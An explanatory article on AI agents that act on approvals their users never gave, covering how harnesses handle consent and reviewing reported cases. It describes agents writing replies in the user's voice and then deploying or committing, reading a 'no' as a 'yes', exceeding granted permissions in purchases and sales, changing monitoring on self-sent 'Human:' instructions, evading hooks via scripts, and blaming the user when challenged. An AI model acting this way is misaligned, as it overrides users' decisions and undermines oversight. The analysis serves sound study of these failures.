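# AI agents that act on approval their users never gave

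## How an agent asks for permission and receives an answer

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run commands, send messages or buy things for its user. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so agents often ask permission first. Sometimes an agent receives no answer and goes ahead as though the user had agreed. In other cases, it writes the user's reply itself and later insists that the user sent it. A *fabricated approval* is a favourable answer that no authorised person gave, but that the agent treats as given and acts on.

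The model only produces text. A program around it, the *harness*, builds the model's input, runs the tools that the model calls and shows prompts to the user. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its coding product Claude Code as a harness in this sense. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also distinguishes the agent, which is the model-driven loop of decisions, from the harness, which is the software around it, but uses the two terms "somewhat interchangeably". Mixing them is harmless for most purposes but not when discussing consent, because a question that the model wrote and a prompt that the harness displayed can look much alike on a screen and work quite differently.

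### What the model reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next token. That token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats. Chat models work the same way, which is the central point of *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for developers. Before each call to the model, software converts the list of messages into one long sequence and inserts markers, called *role labels*, that show which party each message came from. One party's message in the record is a *turn*. The markers can differ even between models that share a base. Of two chat models built on Mistral-7B, one has markers for the start and end of the user's messages, and the other has a label for each speaker.

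OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a message format with five roles. System and developer messages contain settings and instructions, user messages contain the person's input, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. OpenAI ranks the roles in that order, from most to least authority, and the model is supposed to follow the ranking when instructions conflict. A "yes" in a user message therefore carries more authority than a "yes" in an assistant message.

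A message's label does not prove who wrote it, though. In its API reference, OpenAI says only that messages labeled "assistant" are presumed to have been generated by the model. The "user" label is even less reliable, because the harness fills in those messages, usually but not always with what the user wrote. In the code samples of Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the result of a tool call goes back to the model in a message whose role is "user". If a model keeps returning empty responses, Anthropic suggests as a last resort that the developer's code add a user message with the words "Please continue".

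### How a turn ends

A model stops after its own reply because it produces a *stop token*, a special token that the software treats as the signal to end generation. Next-token prediction alone would not make it stop there. In the gpt-oss format, one stop token follows the final answer and another follows a tool call. The marker that closes other messages does not end generation, because the model may go on to write another message.

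The harness then checks why the model stopped. In Anthropic's sample loop, if the model stopped to call a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. If it stopped for any other reason, the code ends the loop and returns the response. One request can lead to dozens of actions this way without the user typing anything in between.

A question in plain text stops the agent only if the model ends its turn after asking it. If the model adds a tool call in the same turn, this loop runs the tool. The model predicts where to end its turn from the preceding text. Anthropic warns developers against adding text after every tool result, because Claude picks up the pattern and ends its turn too early. The opposite error is also possible. Chat software normally adds the label that opens the assistant's reply, and Hugging Face warns that without it a model may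 continue the user's message instead of answering it.

An invented example shows what this looks like in the record. A user wants more room on a server. With the role labels in parentheses, the stream might run:

> (user) The build server is full. Please free some space. (assistant) The folder old-backups takes up 40 GB. Shall I delete it? (user) Not yet, I still need the March backup. (assistant) I'll leave it alone and look elsewhere.

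Here the model ended its turn after the question. The harness stopped generation, waited, and put the user label in front of the words that the user typed. In the second version the model does not stop:

> (user) The build server is full, please free some space. (assistant) The folder old-backups takes up 40 GB. Shall I delete it? The user's reply: yes, go ahead. Thank you, I am deleting it now. (tool call) delete old-backups

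There is only one user label in this stream, and the model wrote everything after the assistant label. Software can easily confirm this from the labels. But the model's next token depends on the whole sequence, which now contains a question, a "yes" and an action that follows from the "yes".

In a harder variant, the model could conceivably also write the marker for a new user turn. If the format lets the model open new messages by itself, a header with the user's role takes only a few more tokens, and the surrounding software must reject it. Anthropic's interface lets developers set their own stop sequences, which are strings that end generation, and a developer could use one to stop generation when the model starts to write a user turn.

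### Consent as text and consent as state

Agents ask for consent in four ways: a question in plain text, a structured question tool, a permission prompt before a tool call, and a plan that the user must accept before work starts. They differ in what happens when no one answers and in the form a "yes" takes. It can be consent as text, a passage in the record that the model reads and can misread or overlook, or consent as enforced state, a decision that the harness records outside the conversation and checks before it lets an action run. At an *approval gate*, the harness blocks an action until it has recorded the user's approval, and the model cannot open the gate by writing that the user agreed.

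In *compaction*, the harness replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits the model's input limit. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit a restriction the user set only in conversation, such as an instruction to wait for review before deploying, whereas a rule in the settings stays in place.

### A question in plain text

The model writes "Shall I delete it?" and ends its turn. If no one answers, nothing happens, because the harness doesn't call the model again until new input arrives.

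Ending a turn with a question to the user is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The harness treats it as an ordinary finished turn and keeps no record that a question is open. It therefore doesn't block any action while the question is unanswered, and the next message restarts the model, whatever the message contains and wherever it came from. Some software distinguishes a finished turn from an interruption for human input. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has a separate stop reason for each, but a question written as ordinary prose would presumably count as a finished turn.

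An agent receives approval only as text. The model has to determine whether that text came from the user, answers the question the agent asked, and covers the action the agent is about to take.

### A structured question tool

In Claude Code, the model can call a tool named AskUserQuestion with one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. The harness shows the questions to the user and pauses execution mid-task until a response comes back. Anthropic contrasts this with an ordinary turn, in which Claude finishes and waits for the next message.

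In Claude Code, a question stays open until the user answers, unless the user has opted into a timeout. When the timeout expires, the dialog closes and the model proceeds on its own judgment. Anthropic had earlier made the timeout the default but changed this in a later release. According to Anthropic, a call to AskUserQuestion goes to the user even when it matches a rule that pre-approves tools. In one mode for unattended runs, the harness denies anything that would prompt the user, including these questions, and the model receives a denial indicating that it cannot ask.

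The harness sends the user's answers to the model as text, pairing each question with the label of the option the user picked. If the user types an answer instead, Claude Code relays it in neutral wording so that the model follows what the user wrote, which may be a request to wait. Developers who build their own applications on Claude Code write the code that shows the questions and returns the selections. The model's only evidence that a person made the choice is what that code returns.

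So the harness makes the model wait for the user's answer but does not make it follow that answer. If the user picks "keep the backups" and the model then calls a tool to delete them, only a separate permission check can block the call. OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the documentation for a similar tool in another agent, reserves the tool for decisions that belong to the user and rules out routine confirmation. This is consistent with using a question tool to find out what the user wants, but not to block actions.

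### A permission prompt before a tool call

With a permission prompt, the model issues a tool call and the harness decides whether the call may run. The model does not have to ask for permission itself.

Claude Code checks each tool call in up to six steps: the developer's own scripts (hooks); rules that forbid certain calls; rules that require a prompt; the session's *permission mode*, which sets what the agent may do without asking; rules that allow certain calls; and last, a function that asks the user. If the user allows the call, the tool runs with the input the model requested, unless the application changes it first. If the user refuses, the harness blocks the tool, and the model receives a message with the reason. The user's approval is enforced state. Its simplest form, which permits one call with the input shown to the user, is close to an *action-bound approval*, a record that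 is valid only for one action with its exact parameters.

If no one answers, the call does not run. According to Anthropic, permission prompts in Claude Code never resolve themselves while the user is idle. If the user may be away longer than the program can reasonably keep running, a hook can defer the decision so that the program exits and resumes later. When there is no one to ask, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and has not received it from a rule, a hook or the application. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* covers an agent kit that returns an error if the developer has supplied no function to handle the request. The sample code in Anthropic's guide for developers treats any input other than "y" as a refusal.

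Users can review only the calls that trigger a permission prompt. If a user approves a call and chooses to have the approval remembered, later matching calls run without a prompt. One permission mode lets file edits and common file commands, including deletion, run without a prompt inside the working folder, and another skips nearly all prompts. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews proposed actions before they run and makes most of these decisions in place of the user. It checks the user's messages for permissions and limits, so consent again depends partly on what the user wrote. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

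### A plan that the user must accept

In Claude Code's plan mode, one approval comes before a whole piece of work. The model reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and the harness blocks edits to the source files until the user approves. The block does not apply in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made available the mode that skips permission checks.

When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and either let the agent work in auto mode or review each edit, or they can send the agent back to planning. If the user doesn't answer, the plan stays unapproved and edits stay blocked, because plan approval counts as a permission prompt and never resolves automatically when the user is idle.

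Here too, the harness enforces the user's "yes", but less specifically. Approving the plan moves the session from plan mode to the permission mode the user chose, and that mode's rules then determine what runs. If a user accepts a five-step plan and picks auto mode, the harness applies the rules of auto mode rather than treating the five steps as a list of permitted actions. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan if pressed while the approval prompt is open.

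This procedure applies only when plan mode is on. In another mode, an agent can write a numbered plan into the chat and end with "Shall I start?", and the user may well mistake this for the same procedure. But the question is only plain text, and the harness blocks nothing while the agent waits for a reply.

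## Reported cases of agents acting on approval nobody gave

The best-documented cases of fabricated approval come from blog and forum posts by programmers who used coding agents between late 2025 and May 2026. In most of these cases, the agent wrote a message as if from the user and then acted on it. In one group of reports, from users of the code editor Cursor, the harness almost certainly supplied the message.

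### Replies in the user's voice

Gareth Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases from late January 2026. In one, he had asked Claude Code to run a local preview of his draft article and tell him the five worst typos or errors. The agent found five, and Dwyer agrees that they were bad. Then it wrote, as if it were Dwyer, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It followed this instruction by running its deploy skill, a packaged procedure for publishing his site, and the draft went online with the typos in it.

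Dwyer asked the agent whether it had really just done that. It answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" and offered to fix all five errors. It then corrected them and published the article again. Dwyer had asked only for a list, and he doesn't mention requesting either deployment. He says the episode did no real harm, but it scared him that the agent had given itself a command to use a potentially destructive skill and still got the speaker wrong when it looked back at the conversation.

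Nothing in Dwyer's account suggests that the agent had asked whether to deploy, so there was no unanswered question for it to misread. The invented message brought up deployment unprompted and dismissed the errors the agent had just reported.

In the other case, Dwyer had set the agent to look for cheap flights, and it failed to cover all the routes. It asked him whether it should search again for the missing ones or whether he had enough to work with, then answered its own question: "That's enough, thanks!" In the same reply, it said it was good that "we" had got past a captcha (a test that websites use to keep automated visitors out), picked out an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg as the best deal, and said that Dwyer would check the remaining routes himself on Skyscanner, a flight comparison site.

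In this case, the agent invented an answer that authorised it to stop working and left the rest of the job to the user. Dwyer calls this case more benign because he could tell the agent to carry on. He still found the level of detail weird, including the small talk and the plan the agent had made on his behalf.

Since about June 2025, Dwyer had been running Claude Code and similar agents with permission checks switched off, on his own computer and some low-importance servers, and he had watched them less closely since December. He doesn't say whether the checks were off in the session with the typos. If they were, the harness was not set to pause and show him the deployment before it ran. In those months he had also seen two ordinary accidents, both of which he quickly reversed. One agent deleted a backup file before using it, and another deployed to the wrong project. He regards the invented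 messages as a different kind of problem because the agent mistook them for his orders.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) reproduces a screenshot of a report from the r/Anthropic forum on Reddit. Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. An H100 is an expensive Nvidia processor for AI work, and programmers often rent machines that contain one. Tearing down such a machine means shutting it off and giving it up, which can destroy any data stored only there. The word "too" suggests that the user had ordered the removal of something else and that the agent extended the order, but Dwyer doesn't give the earlier part of the conversation.

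He also doesn't say whether the agent tore the machine down or whether the user lost anything. Many of the replies on Reddit said the user should not have let an agent near a production system with data worth keeping. Dwyer thinks this misses the point. People who work with an agent for months learn what mistakes it tends to make and decide how closely to watch it based on that, and an agent that issues its own orders in their name doesn't fit what they have learned. The H100 case is weaker evidence than his own two because it rests on a second-hand screenshot, but like the typo case, it includes an invented order followed by a denial.

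### A yes that arrives with an automatic notice

Dwyer's April article reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One of the people who responded, Daniel Janus (nathell on the site), had a case of his own. He had put the full session log online as *Claude Conversation Log* (2026).

Janus's *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude* describes a session from 16 March 2026 in which he was using Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 to rewrite Concraft, a program that assigns grammatical categories to Polish words, from the programming language Haskell into Clojure. The agent wrote, "Shall I commit this progress?" Committing saves the current state of the code in the project's version history. Before Janus answered, several background commands ended, and the harness notified the model. The agent then wrote: "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress. The decodeFloat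 discovery was key."

Janus had said none of this. He thinks the model mistook the notices for input from him, found no answer to its question in them, and so answered in his name. As in the flight search, the invented user is pleased with the agent's work. The agent itself had made the decodeFloat discovery, which concerned how Haskell encodes decimal numbers, and listed it first among its key discoveries in its closing summary of the project.

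The invented reply was also close to what the real user, Janus, might have typed. He describes his part in the hour or so of work as a round of "Continue"s and "Yes please"s, and he supervised very little. A commit is easy to undo, and he reports no damage. The case is still valuable because the order of events is clear. The agent asked a question, background commands interrupted, and the agent invented an answer.

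A second user saw the same sequence of events at the end of March, again with Opus 4.6. The user posted an excerpt in the comments under *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, an April 2026 post by Edward James Young on the forum LessWrong. The agent had offered to commit some work and to update CLAUDE.md, the file that holds a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. A notice then arrived that a background agent had finished an experiment. It was followed by a reply that the user had not typed, agreeing to both proposals and adding that "the default adversary is double-rl going forward".

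The agent had asked only whether to update the file, but the invented reply also told it to write a new default setting for the project's experiments there. If the agent had done so, later sessions would have read the setting as an established rule. After the agent had read one file, the user interrupted and wrote, "Uhhh.... I didn't type that". This time the agent accepted that the user hadn't written the message. It called the message strange because it "appeared as if it came from you but wasn't yours", said it would disregard it, and reported that it had made no changes.

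Anthropic has since reworded its notices about background tasks so that they state that no human input has occurred.

Young's own cases come from agents working unattended. He and another user had Claude Code running in a loop to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a machine learning model. Over a couple of days in April, they noticed that between checks the agent sometimes sent itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then followed the instructions in it. Some of these instructions were to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. Young shows one example from each of two model versions, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

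No one is there to object in such a loop, so an altered monitoring routine can run until somebody reads the log. The user who caught the invented CLAUDE.md instruction was at the keyboard and stopped the agent within seconds or minutes. Young doesn't report a failed run or any lost work. He asked readers whether they had seen similar behaviour, especially outside autonomous loops, and the CLAUDE.md excerpt came to light as a result.

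### A plan that Cursor started by itself

Cursor's plan mode, like Claude Code's, is supposed to wait for the user's approval. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a late 2025 bug report on Cursor's user forum, a user describes asking the agent to save the plan they were working on to a file in case of a crash. The user walked away from the laptop while the agent was writing the file and came back to find that the agent had started carrying out the plan. It was the second time this had happened.

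The user told the agent that no one had accepted the plan. The agent replied that the user had instructed it to implement the plan as specified. When the user asked where, the agent quoted a paragraph that began "Implement the plan as specified, it is attached for your reference". The rest of the paragraph contained a note that the to-do items already existed and instructions not to edit the plan file or stop before completing every item. The user had not written any of it. The agent apologised for the confusion and said that it had received the text as a user query.

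A member of Cursor's staff confirmed that plan mode was jumping to implementation without approval, called the unexplained message "especially concerning" and asked for a screenshot showing where "this hallucinated message" appeared. But the model probably hadn't hallucinated it, because the same paragraph appears word for word in another user's forum post, *Customize build plan mode message*. That user asks Cursor to make the text editable and says Cursor sends it to the AI automatically whenever someone clicks the "Build" button under a plan.

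A model that made up a user's reply would be very unlikely to produce the exact wording of a product's built-in message, and other people encountered the same wording. The user who filed the first report reproduced the failure in a fresh test project about a metro network. After the agent created the plan file, Cursor switched to the mode in which the agent may edit code, and the agent again attributed the paragraph to the user. Another report, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, quotes the same text from a session in Cursor's command-line version, where it appeared inside a tag that marked it as the user's query.

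Cursor almost certainly inserted the message, and the agent was right that it had received one labeled as the user's. No one has publicly explained what triggered it. An accidental click on "Build" would produce the same record, but both users were away from their desks when the work started, and the user of the command-line version firmly rules out a click. The other explanation is that the software moved from planning to building without any action by the user.

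The command-line case has the most serious claim of damage. The user reports deleted and modified files, lost data and almost 50 new files "full of unplanned garbage". Most of the report is an analysis that the user had Cursor's agent write to document the bug. The analysis gives the number of new files as 50 or more and describes other changes only in general terms. It doesn't mention a deletion, so the user's statement is the only evidence of data loss. The agent listed four possible causes and concluded that the tool for creating plans had confirmed the plan automatically. This is an informed guess, because the agent could see the text it had been given, but nothing in the report suggests that it had examined Cursor's code. In reply, Cursor's staff thanked the user for "your root cause analysis", although the user had said that Cursor wrote it.

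### "I choose B"

A later report from the same forum combines both sources of invented messages. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* describes a session on 27 May 2026 in which Cursor was running Opus 4.7. The agent had reached a stopping point and offered a choice between options A, B and C. A message then appeared that read "我选B", Chinese for "I choose B". It was formatted like a real user message, with the word "Human:", the day, time and time zone, and Cursor's tags for a user's query. The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as though they had.

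The same session contained other messages that the user had not written. One told the agent that its previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue where it left off. Another was the word "Stop" in square brackets.

Cursor's staff confirmed two separate bugs. The editor was adding its message about an interruption even after the agent had finished its reply, which restarted the model. The model was also repeating the markers that Cursor puts around user messages, and because Cursor did not neutralise them, the model's text could pass for a user message. According to this explanation, the editor wrote the order to continue and the model wrote "I choose B". Young's agents, which ran in a different product but in one case used the same model, opened the messages they sent to themselves with the same word, "Human:".

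According to the staff, the two bugs together produced a loop that used up tokens. The user found several large requests to the model within a few minutes and saw usage approach 92 percent of the included allowance. The user worried that an agent might edit files or commit changes on invented instructions, but reported no such damage. Cursor paid about $30 in compensation. The user, who had been on the Ultra plan for over two months, considered this out of proportion to the lost trust and stopped using the product. Staff later wrote that newer versions had made the false interruptions much less common, and that they were still tracking the fake user messages.

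### How much the reports can establish

The people who reported these cases selected themselves, and they were more likely to notice some failures than others. Dwyer suspects that people see the problem only when the agent "gives itself permission to do something bad". Janus's case supports him. On 26 March, ten days after the session, Janus published a long and admiring account of his project that did not mention the invented reply. He brought it up in April, after Dwyer's article had made the subject popular. Users have little reason to look back at an invented "yes" that matches what they would have said. The number of public reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of events, and a jump in reports after a widely read article may reflect attention alone.

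Users can also be wrong about what they did. In Claude Code, as described above, a single keystroke can approve a plan by accident, and the user may then sincerely deny having approved it. This is unlikely to explain the Cursor cases, because those users were away from their computers. Dwyer's cases don't depend on his memory, because his screenshots show the invented text in the agent's own output.

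Only Janus published a complete session. The rest of the record is screenshots, pasted excerpts and retellings, and Dwyer's readers saw the H100 case without its beginning or end. Even a complete session, as users normally see it, isn't enough to establish who produced a disputed message. *Claude Conversation Log*, for example, is formatted for human readers, with headings for the user and for Claude. An investigator also needs the raw input to the model, with its role labels, and the harness's record of what the user typed. Dwyer, who had neither, first assumed that the harness was mislabelling the model's text, but he became less sure when readers described similar failures in other products, including ChatGPT's website.

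The agent's answer when challenged is not much help either in working out what happened. Dwyer's agent wrongly blamed him, and the agent in the LessWrong excerpt dropped its claim as soon as the user objected. The agent in Cursor's plan mode said that the text had come to it as a user query, and the evidence supports that, but to the user its reply looked no different from that of Dwyer's agent.

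No one who reported a case could say how often it happens. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day in January and then not again for months. The response to his article convinced him that the problem was widespread, but a large audience will turn up examples of even a rare failure. Cursor's staff confirmed their bugs in these threads without giving figures. Calculating a rate would require counting how often an agent with an open question received something other than an answer from the user, and how often it then went ahead.

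Agents sometimes wait when they should. In one *Claude Code transcript*, published on the programmer Simon Willison's website, a script attached to the harness sent the agent a message saying that it had not yet uploaded a commit. The message included the instruction "Please push these changes to the remote repository." The agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had not explicitly approved the upload. It then wrote, "Still waiting for your go-ahead to push," and the user replied with a correction to the last line of the text. People rarely file bug reports about sessions like this, so they become public only by chance.

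A developer could test for this behaviour by leaving a question unanswered, sending the agent an automatic notice, and counting how often it writes its own reply or acts without one, over many trials under varying conditions. The test should include long sessions, because Dwyer's readers associated the failure with conversations close to the model's input limit. It should also include several companies' models, because the existing cases can't support a comparison. Claude models were involved in every case described here except those from Cursor's plan mode, where the reports don't identify the model. Many of the other known reports of agents proceeding without an answer come from Anthropic's public issue tracker for Claude Code, and an equally frequent failure in a product without a public tracker would produce far fewer known reports.

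## What counts as a fabricated approval

An agent that acts without permission may have invented an approval, but it may also have acted without waiting for an answer, or done more than the user approved. Users tend to complain about all three in the same terms, because each time the agent did something they had not agreed to. The causes differ, so a fix for one often does nothing for another.

### Four conditions

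A fabricated approval meets four conditions:

1. The action needed a decision from someone.
2. No authorised person made a favourable decision about it.
3. The agent treats or reports a favourable decision as made.
4. The agent acts on that basis.

Without the first condition, the definition would include many harmless remarks. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a crash, and the agent writes "You're happy for me to open the log" and opens it. The user never said so, but the request to fix the crash covered it. An action needs the user's decision if the harness's settings require one, if the user has reserved the decision, or if the action goes beyond the task, as Dwyer's deployment did. It also needs one if the agent has asked, because a user who reads "Shall I commit this?" can reasonably expect nothing to happen before they reply. This last criterion is debatable, since agents often ask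 about things they are free to do.

The settings matter because the same edit can need the user's approval in one mode and not in another. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier that reviews tool calls in auto mode is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. An ordinary edit to a project file therefore doesn't need the user's approval in that mode. If the agent reports that the user approved the edit, the report is false, but the agent could have made the edit without approval.

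The second condition excludes approvals that a user gave and later forgot or regretted. The word "authorised" matters because a web page, an automatic notice or another agent can supply a "yes" without having the right to.

Under the second condition, an approval can count as fabricated even if the user would have agreed. In a Hacker News thread from March 2026, reproduced on frontpage, a programmer with the username bjackman described an agent that asked whether to go ahead with an implementation, wrote "Yes, go ahead" itself and started. Someone replied that whenever they had seen this happen, "yes" was obviously the correct answer. In bjackman's case it was "a strong no", because bjackman often used the agent only to ask questions about code and told it in capital letters not to write any. Both cases count because the agent did the same thing each time, and its guess was right in one of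 them only by luck.

The third condition separates fabricated approval from unauthorised action in general. It requires evidence beyond the action itself, such as an invented reply, reasoning that relies on the user's agreement, or a message telling the user that they agreed. If going ahead were enough to show that the agent treated consent as given, the condition would exclude nothing. An explanation the agent gives only after a complaint is weaker evidence, because the model may be producing a justification that played no part in the action.

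The fourth condition excludes invented answers that have no effect. For example, the LessWrong reader's agent invented an instruction about CLAUDE.md, but the reader stopped the agent before it changed any files. A researcher measuring how often models write their users' replies should count that case, but one counting unauthorised changes should not.

Consent can fail in four ways. It is *missing* if nobody answered and the agent doesn't claim otherwise. It is *invented* if nobody answered but the agent treats a "yes" as given. It is *exceeded* if the agent goes beyond a real "yes", and *ignored* if the agent goes ahead after a refusal. An invented "yes" becomes a fabricated approval when the agent acts on it. An ignored refusal can also become one if the agent treats the refusal as agreement.

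### Going ahead while the question is open

*Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests* is a bug report about Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. A user reports that the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed a change to a file, asked for permission and made the edit in the same turn. The model's thought trace, a visible record of its reasoning, included the words "Awaiting User Confirmation".

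The agent changed the file without consent, but it did not fabricate an approval. It had asked a question that required a decision, and nobody made one. In the passages the user quotes, the agent never treats the user as having agreed, and its thought trace suggests it did not assume agreement.

When the user objected, the agent wrote that it had "bundled my explanation and my action together" and that the system runs tool calls as soon as the model generates them. This is the agent's own account, but it fits how an ordinary agent loop works. "Awaiting User Confirmation" was probably just text, though the user took it for a state the editor had entered. A harness that had recorded such a state should have blocked the edit.

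The evidence from Cursor is thinner. In the thread *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, about an April 2026 version of the editor, the original poster had the model carry out one plan, returned to plan mode in the same chat and found it writing code again. Someone replied that this was a known issue and suggested starting a new chat, because a long earlier conversation makes the model more likely to go back to working as an agent.

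The user doesn't mention the agent claiming approval for the new work, so consent again appears to be missing. But the user had presumably approved the earlier plan. If the agent had cited that approval to justify writing more code, this would be a case of exceeded consent.

The Cursor user who came back to almost 50 unwanted files seems to have had the same problem, but in that session the agent did claim consent. When asked how it had got out of plan mode, it answered that the "user said implement the plan". According to the analysis in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, the agent's input included reminders not to make edits until it received explicit instructions, but to go ahead if the user wanted the plan carried out. Cursor almost certainly inserted a message labeled as the user's, and that message met the exception.

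All four conditions hold, so this was a fabricated approval even though the model probably made nothing up. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the false message, but a developer looking for the fault needs to know, because a better model would have received the same message.

Agents can make unapproved purchases as well as unapproved edits. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, uses a personal agent from the startup Instinct. She told The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that she had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

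Benning says the agent sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and that this purchase bypassed the link because it used store credit. If she is right, Instinct tied its check to the payment method instead of the purchase. The agent bought the bikini without her consent, but she doesn't describe it claiming that she had given it, so on her account this isn't a fabricated approval. It would be one if a log showed that the agent had recorded her as approving the purchase.

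### A "no" that became a "yes"

bjackman commented in the thread for *Shall i implement it?* (bretonium, 2026), which shows a more surprising failure. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether to implement a plan, the user answered "no", and the agent went ahead. Several commenters identified the harness as OpenCode, a coding agent not made by Anthropic. When readers suspected that an earlier instruction had told the agent not to ask for permission, bretonium published the full session.

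A commenter on frontpage quoted the agent's reasoning. The agent first took "no" as an objection to the question, meaning "just do it, stop asking". It then found a notice from the harness that its mode had changed from plan to build and that it was no longer read-only. It concluded, "This confirms the user wants me to just implement it without asking."

Some commenters partly excused the agent because they thought the user had sent mixed signals, apparently by switching to build mode and then typing "no". One pointed out that in some coding agents, changing the mode is the only way to approve a plan. Others argued that a user who wanted nothing done would not reply, so any reply suggests there is work to do. Another commenter disagreed, writing that a yes/no question "implies the ability to handle either choice".

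The second view is more convincing. Switching to build mode lets the agent edit files, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should carry out this plan. The agent had asked the user that, and the user had answered "no". When someone in the thread asked why anyone would send a bare "no", bretonium replied that they had decided they didn't want the feature.

This was therefore both an ignored refusal and a fabricated approval. The agent reasoned its way to an approval the user had not given and acted on it, rather than overlooking the "no" or deciding to defy it.

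An agent can also ignore a refusal without claiming agreement. Another commenter in the thread uses hooks to block certain commands, and reports that Claude Code gets around the hooks by putting a forbidden command in a script and running the script. As the commenter describes it, the agent doesn't pretend that anyone has lifted the refusal, so the case fails the third condition.

### A real "yes" that went too far

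Meta's Muse is a personal agent that can negotiate for its user and keep working in the background. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. While the buyer was waiting outside, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

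Mint reported that Robb at first said he had approved neither the deal nor the pickup. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Robb later went through Muse's records with Meta's team and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to message interested buyers. The messages used a template containing a pickup address he had entered himself. Meta's review found no breach of the privacy settings. Robb had misunderstood how much he was allowing; he explained in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that he had expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer.

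Robb's permission covered sending the address, but it is less clear whether it covered accepting the offer. He had agreed to messages, and Muse sold the keyboard by sending one. When a user gives an agent permission to use a channel, the agent can do anything that channel allows, including making a deal. The best verdict is that Muse exceeded Robb's consent when it accepted the offer. On a broader reading of "Allow Always", he had consented to that too, and the fault lies in how Meta asked him. Either way, Muse relied on a choice that Robb had really made. It did invent a statement in his name, "Yep, I'm here!", but that was a false claim about where he was, not an approval.

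Muse made a more clear-cut mistake with another item, when it seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press. Robb had authorised the bargaining only down to that minimum, so there was little room to misunderstand what he had agreed to.

Benning had a similar experience with Instinct when she let it handle her dinner reservations on a trip to New York. The agent told her, "I went ahead and booked this", for a night when it knew she had other plans. She had to have it cancel the reservation and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. She had given it general permission to book dinners, but that permission didn't cover a night when she already had plans.

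Coding agents also go beyond the tasks they were given. In one example from Anthropic, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. Auto mode's classifier blocks this because the deployment could affect shared systems. A user who asks for a deployment has not agreed to skip the checks.

In all these cases, someone had said "yes" to something, and the agent was wrong about how much that allowed. With a fabricated approval, the agent is wrong about what the person answered, or whether they answered at all. The first mistake can turn into the second. Suppose a user agrees to the deletion of a folder called old-backups, and the agent also deletes the archive folder. If its reason is that the archive seemed to be more of the same, it has exceeded its permission. If its reason is "You approved deleting both folders", it has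 acted on an answer the user never gave.

### An invented refusal

An agent could also write "No, leave it" in the user's name and drop the matter. This may be the same *speaker attribution error*, in which a model mistakes text from one source, such as itself, for text from another, such as the user. But a refusal approves nothing, so it doesn't meet the third condition. The user loses work they might have wanted and may never find out why.

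An invented refusal counts as a fabricated approval if it excuses the agent from something it was supposed to do. If an agent asks whether to run the tests, answers "No, skip them" for the user and hands over untested code, it has used the invented "no" as permission to skip the tests. Dwyer's agent did the same kind of thing when it ended its flight search with an invented "That's enough, thanks!" An invented answer is a fabricated approval when it permits what the agent does next, including stopping early.

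| Case | Consent needed | Consent given | Consent claimed | Action taken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity edit | Yes, the agent asked | No | No, it noted that it was waiting | Edited the file | Missing |
| Cursor, Opus 4.6 in plan mode | Yes | Not for the new work | None reported | Wrote code | Missing |
| Cursor, "implement the plan" message | Yes | No | Yes, citing the message | Carried out the plan | Invented; fabricated approval |
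| "Yes, go ahead" (bjackman) | Yes, the agent asked | No | Yes, in the user's voice | Started the implementation | Invented; fabricated approval |
| "Shall I implement it?" "No" | Yes, the agent asked | Refused | Yes, in its reasoning | Implemented the plan | Ignored; fabricated approval |
| Muse, keyboard sale | Yes, to accept an offer | For messages | No new "yes" reported | Agreed to the sale | Exceeded |
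| Muse, price below the minimum | Yes | Only down to the minimum | Seemingly, to the buyer | Suggested a lower price | Exceeded |
| Instinct, swimsuit | Yes | No | None reported | Bought it | Missing |
| Instinct, dinner | Yes, for that night | For reservations in general | None reported | Booked a table | Exceeded |
| Invented refusal | Yes | No answer | No, a refusal | Left the action undone | Not an approval, unless it excuses skipped work |

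### What each kind of failure calls for

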